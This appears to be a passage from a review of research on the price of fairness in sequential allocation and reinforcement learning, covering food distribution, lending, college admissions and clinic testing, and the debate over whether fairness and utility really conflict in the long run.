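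In the hiring simulation, policies trained only for performance already came close to equality between men and women on all five group measures, so training explicitly for equality reduced performance only slightly. In fraud detection, the goals conflicted more, especially performance and equal yield per check, and policies with small differences in performance had large differences in fairness. The performance lost by pursuing fairness therefore depended on the problem, even with the same learning method.

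The curves are approximate because the network may miss better policies, so a gap between two points can reflect poor training rather than a real conflict. A fairness score can also be misleading on its own. Cimpean and colleagues note that a bank that ignores most transactions scores well on one measure of individual fairness, because it treats similar customers alike, but catches little fraud.

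### Equal portions when demand is unknown

Fairness can lead to waste even if all groups are alike. In *Sequential Fair Allocation*, Sinclair, Jain and colleagues (2022) study a food truck that visits *T* stops without knowing how many people will be waiting at later ones. If the driver knew the total number of people in advance, they could give everyone the same portion and have no food left. Otherwise, the driver must either give equal portions small enough to last, which may leave some food unused, or adjust the portions along the way.

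They call the largest gain anyone would get from swapping portions with someone else *envy*. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that every rule for the driver satisfies

$$\text{leftover food}\ \gtrsim\ \min\left\{\sqrt{T},\ \frac{1}{\text{envy}}\right\}$$

With *T* = 10,000 stops, a rule that gives everyone the same portion leaves about 100 units unallocated. Allowing envy of 0.05 can reduce this to about 20. Under the equal-portion rule, the leftover grows with √*T* because random variation typically makes the total number of people differ from its forecast by an amount that grows at that rate.

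Their algorithm reaches this limit, again up to constants and logarithmic factors. It calculates a small portion that the supply will very likely cover for everyone, and a second portion that is larger by the permitted envy. At each stop, it gives the larger portion if that would leave enough food to give everyone later the smaller one. In simulations that included data from a mobile food pantry, the algorithm left less food over and produced less envy than simpler rules.

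This conflict matters less on a longer route, though it remains. With one unit of supply per stop, the unavoidable waste under equal portions falls from about 10 per cent of the supply with 100 stops to 1 per cent with 10,000.

### One round of lending, or a hundred

The length of a programme can change the price of fairness much more when decisions affect people's prospects. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) study a lender that sees each applicant's credit score. People with higher scores are more likely to repay. Repayment earns the lender money and raises the borrower's score, while default loses the lender money and lowers the score. A policy is fair if the groups' average scores differ by at most α after the loans.

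In a single round, they prove that the price can approach 100 per cent as α shrinks, even when the groups' score distributions are almost identical. This result assumes that the lender never makes a loan that is likely both to lose money and to lower the borrower's score. For example, suppose everyone has a score of 20 except for 1 per cent of group A, who have a score of 80, so the group averages differ by 0.6. Only loans to the high scorers are profitable, and each raises the borrower's score by 5 points on average, so lending to all of them would widen the gap to 0.65. If the gap is limited to 0.605, the lender can lend to only a tenth of them and loses 90 per cent of its profit. Lending to group A's low scorers could narrow the gap by pulling down that group's average, but the assumption rules out such loans.

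Over many rounds, a third kind of applicant matters, one whose loan loses money now but is expected to raise their score. Suppose the lender loses 2 per round on such a person for five rounds and then earns 3 per round. The loan loses money over one round but earns a net 275 over 100, so a lender planning for 100 rounds would make it even without a fairness rule. Such lending can also bring the groups' scores closer together.

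Jabbari and Wang prove that, under strong conditions, simple policies of this kind have a price of fairness close to zero in the long run. In the first version, the lender keeps selecting people who have succeeded so far, and the failure rate must start very low and fall by at least two thirds with each success. In the second version, each person gets many attempts before the lender updates their score, and the price of fairness is zero with probability at least 99 per cent. However, this holds only if the permitted gap α is at least as large as the average score of the people the lender never selects. If that average is 30 points out of 100, the guarantee covers only permitted gaps of 30 points or more, which is a weak form of equality.

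The credit-score experiments test only part of this argument. Jabbari and Wang used real FICO scores for White and Black borrowers in the one-round case, where the price fell to zero only at a looser limit than in their synthetic data. The 100-round experiment used a synthetic population of one million. The investment policy produced smaller gaps and more profit than a profit-maximising policy and two policies with fairness limits, but all three looked only one round ahead. This shows the value of planning. Measuring the price would require a comparison with the most profitable policy over all 100 rounds.

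### Parity rules that lower people's prospects

A parity rule chosen by looking only one round ahead can also harm the people it is meant to help, as Lydia Liu and co-authors pointed out about lending in 2018. Suppose repayment raises a credit score by 10 points and default lowers it by 20. A borrower with a 50 per cent chance of repaying then loses 5 points on average. If a lender can equalise approval rates only by lending to such people, the extra loans lower the disadvantaged group's scores and make its members worse candidates for the next loan. Jabbari and Wang note that the outcome can be worse than under profit maximisation alone.

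Later researchers found that the effect of such constraints depends on how people's prospects respond to decisions. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2024) describes work on when these constraints help or harm in the long run. It also tests a constraint in a small lending model, requiring that applicants who start out qualified have similar credit scores across groups over time. In one scenario, repaying a loan exhausts the disadvantaged group's savings and lowers their scores. The constrained lender met the requirement partly by making bad decisions for the advantaged group, which lowered that group's scores too. Both groups ended up worse off than under profit maximisation, and overall equality did not improve.

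Blandin and Kash avoid this by rewarding the lender for profit, for the sum of the two groups' scores and for a smaller gap between those scores. If the sum and the gap have equal weights, the disadvantaged group does no worse than under profit maximisation. The sum of two numbers minus the gap between them is twice the smaller number, so the lender is maximising profit plus a multiple of the lower score. No policy earns more than the profit-maximising one, so another policy can match or beat it on the combined reward only if the lower score is at least as high.

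The guarantee fails if closing the gap has more weight than raising the scores. The lender may then earn a higher reward by lowering both groups' scores, as long as the advantaged group's score falls further. A designer can detect this by reporting each group's outcome alongside the gap, as in the table of targets above.

### How the discount factor creates or removes the conflict

Segal, George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations*, show how patience alone can change the answer. In their model, a college admits 15 per cent of applicants each year and wants as many successful students as possible. Two groups have equal innate ability, but social bias multiplies the success chances of the disadvantaged group, 30 per cent of applicants, by a factor *s* below 1. In one version, role models reduce the bias, so *s* rises next year if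 the college admits more of that group this year:

$$s'=0.7+0.3\times\frac{\text{share of the group admitted}}{0.15}$$

Suppose *s* starts at 0.8. A college that cares only about this year uses the same predicted success threshold for everyone. It admits about 1 per cent of the disadvantaged group, and *s* falls to 0.72. The next year it admits nobody from the group. A college that admits 15 per cent of each group has fewer successful students at first, but *s* rises to 1 and stays there:

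| Policy | Successful students in year 1 (% of applicants) | Successful students in each later year (% of applicants) |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice for the current year | 13.40 | 13.39 |
| Equal admission rates | 13.04 | 13.88 |

Over one year, equal admission produces 2.6 per cent fewer successful students than the short-sighted rule. Even without a fairness term in the calculation, equal admission has produced more successful students in total by the end of the second year, and over an unlimited horizon the college should prefer it if the college's discount factor is above about 0.42.

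Segal and colleagues find the same pattern when they calculate the best policy for many discount factors. More patient policies have less utility and more fairness when measured over one year, but more of both when measured over 150 years. The pattern also appears in a second version of the model, where bias depends on how well the admitted students from each group perform, and in a mixture of the two versions.

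The policies that help the disadvantaged group differ between versions. In the second version, equal admission rates raise *s* only to 0.94, while using the same threshold for everyone raises it to 0.97. The patient college in that version sets a *higher* threshold for the disadvantaged group, because the students admitted from that group then do better and weaken the stereotype. Segal and colleagues point out that some people would consider a higher threshold unfair whatever its long-term effects. A college that does not know which version is true could do harm by choosing the policy that works in the other. When the college had to learn how bias responds, the learning methods that achieved the highest utility were not always the fairest.

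### The dispute over whether the conflict is real

Jabbari and Wang conclude that the conflict between fairness and utility is "largely an artifact of the short horizon", and Segal and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their college. By contrast, Sinclair and colleagues prove that no possible rule avoids the conflict in the food truck problem. Aldridge and colleagues write that "equity does not come for free", although they estimate that the loss is small.

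The two sides are mostly studying different problems. In the lending and college models, serving people today makes them better candidates tomorrow. Testing people at a clinic does not. If the clinic has only 550 kits, moving some from high-risk to low-risk people means finding fewer cases, however much the clinic values future results, and the 18 per cent loss is real. If new kits keep arriving and everyone eventually gets a test, the conflict is only about who goes first. In the two-person clinic, equal testing then reduces the discounted value by about 1 per cent, and by less as the discount factor approaches 1.

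The long-run argument also depends on who receives the later gains. Segal and colleagues assume that a college which admits more disadvantaged students this year will see better applicants from that group next year. But a real college educates a small part of the population, so most of the gain would go to other colleges. Similarly, a borrower whose credit score improves may take the next loan from another lender. The argument is therefore stronger for a national system than for a single institution, which may need a rule or a subsidy to make the same investment.

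Jabbari and Wang's model also has no shared budget, so their lender can invest in one person without refusing another. They leave limited resources to future work. When the budget binds, each investment displaces someone, and the calculation should also include the gains that person loses.

Some of the disagreement comes from objectives that are too narrow rather than horizons that are too short. A clinic that counts only cases found ignores the infections that an early diagnosis prevents. If each diagnosis prevents more infections in group 2, counting them removes part of the apparent loss from the fairness rule. In the clinic with 550 kits, the equal-share plan gives up five cases in group 1 for each extra case it finds in group 2. If finding a case in group 1 prevented no infections, finding one in group 2 would have to prevent four to make up the loss, with each prevented infection counting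 as much as a case found. A health department can compare that number with its epidemiologists' estimates. If it decides to count prevented infections, it should also recalculate the best plan without a fairness rule, because that plan may shift tests towards group 2 as well.
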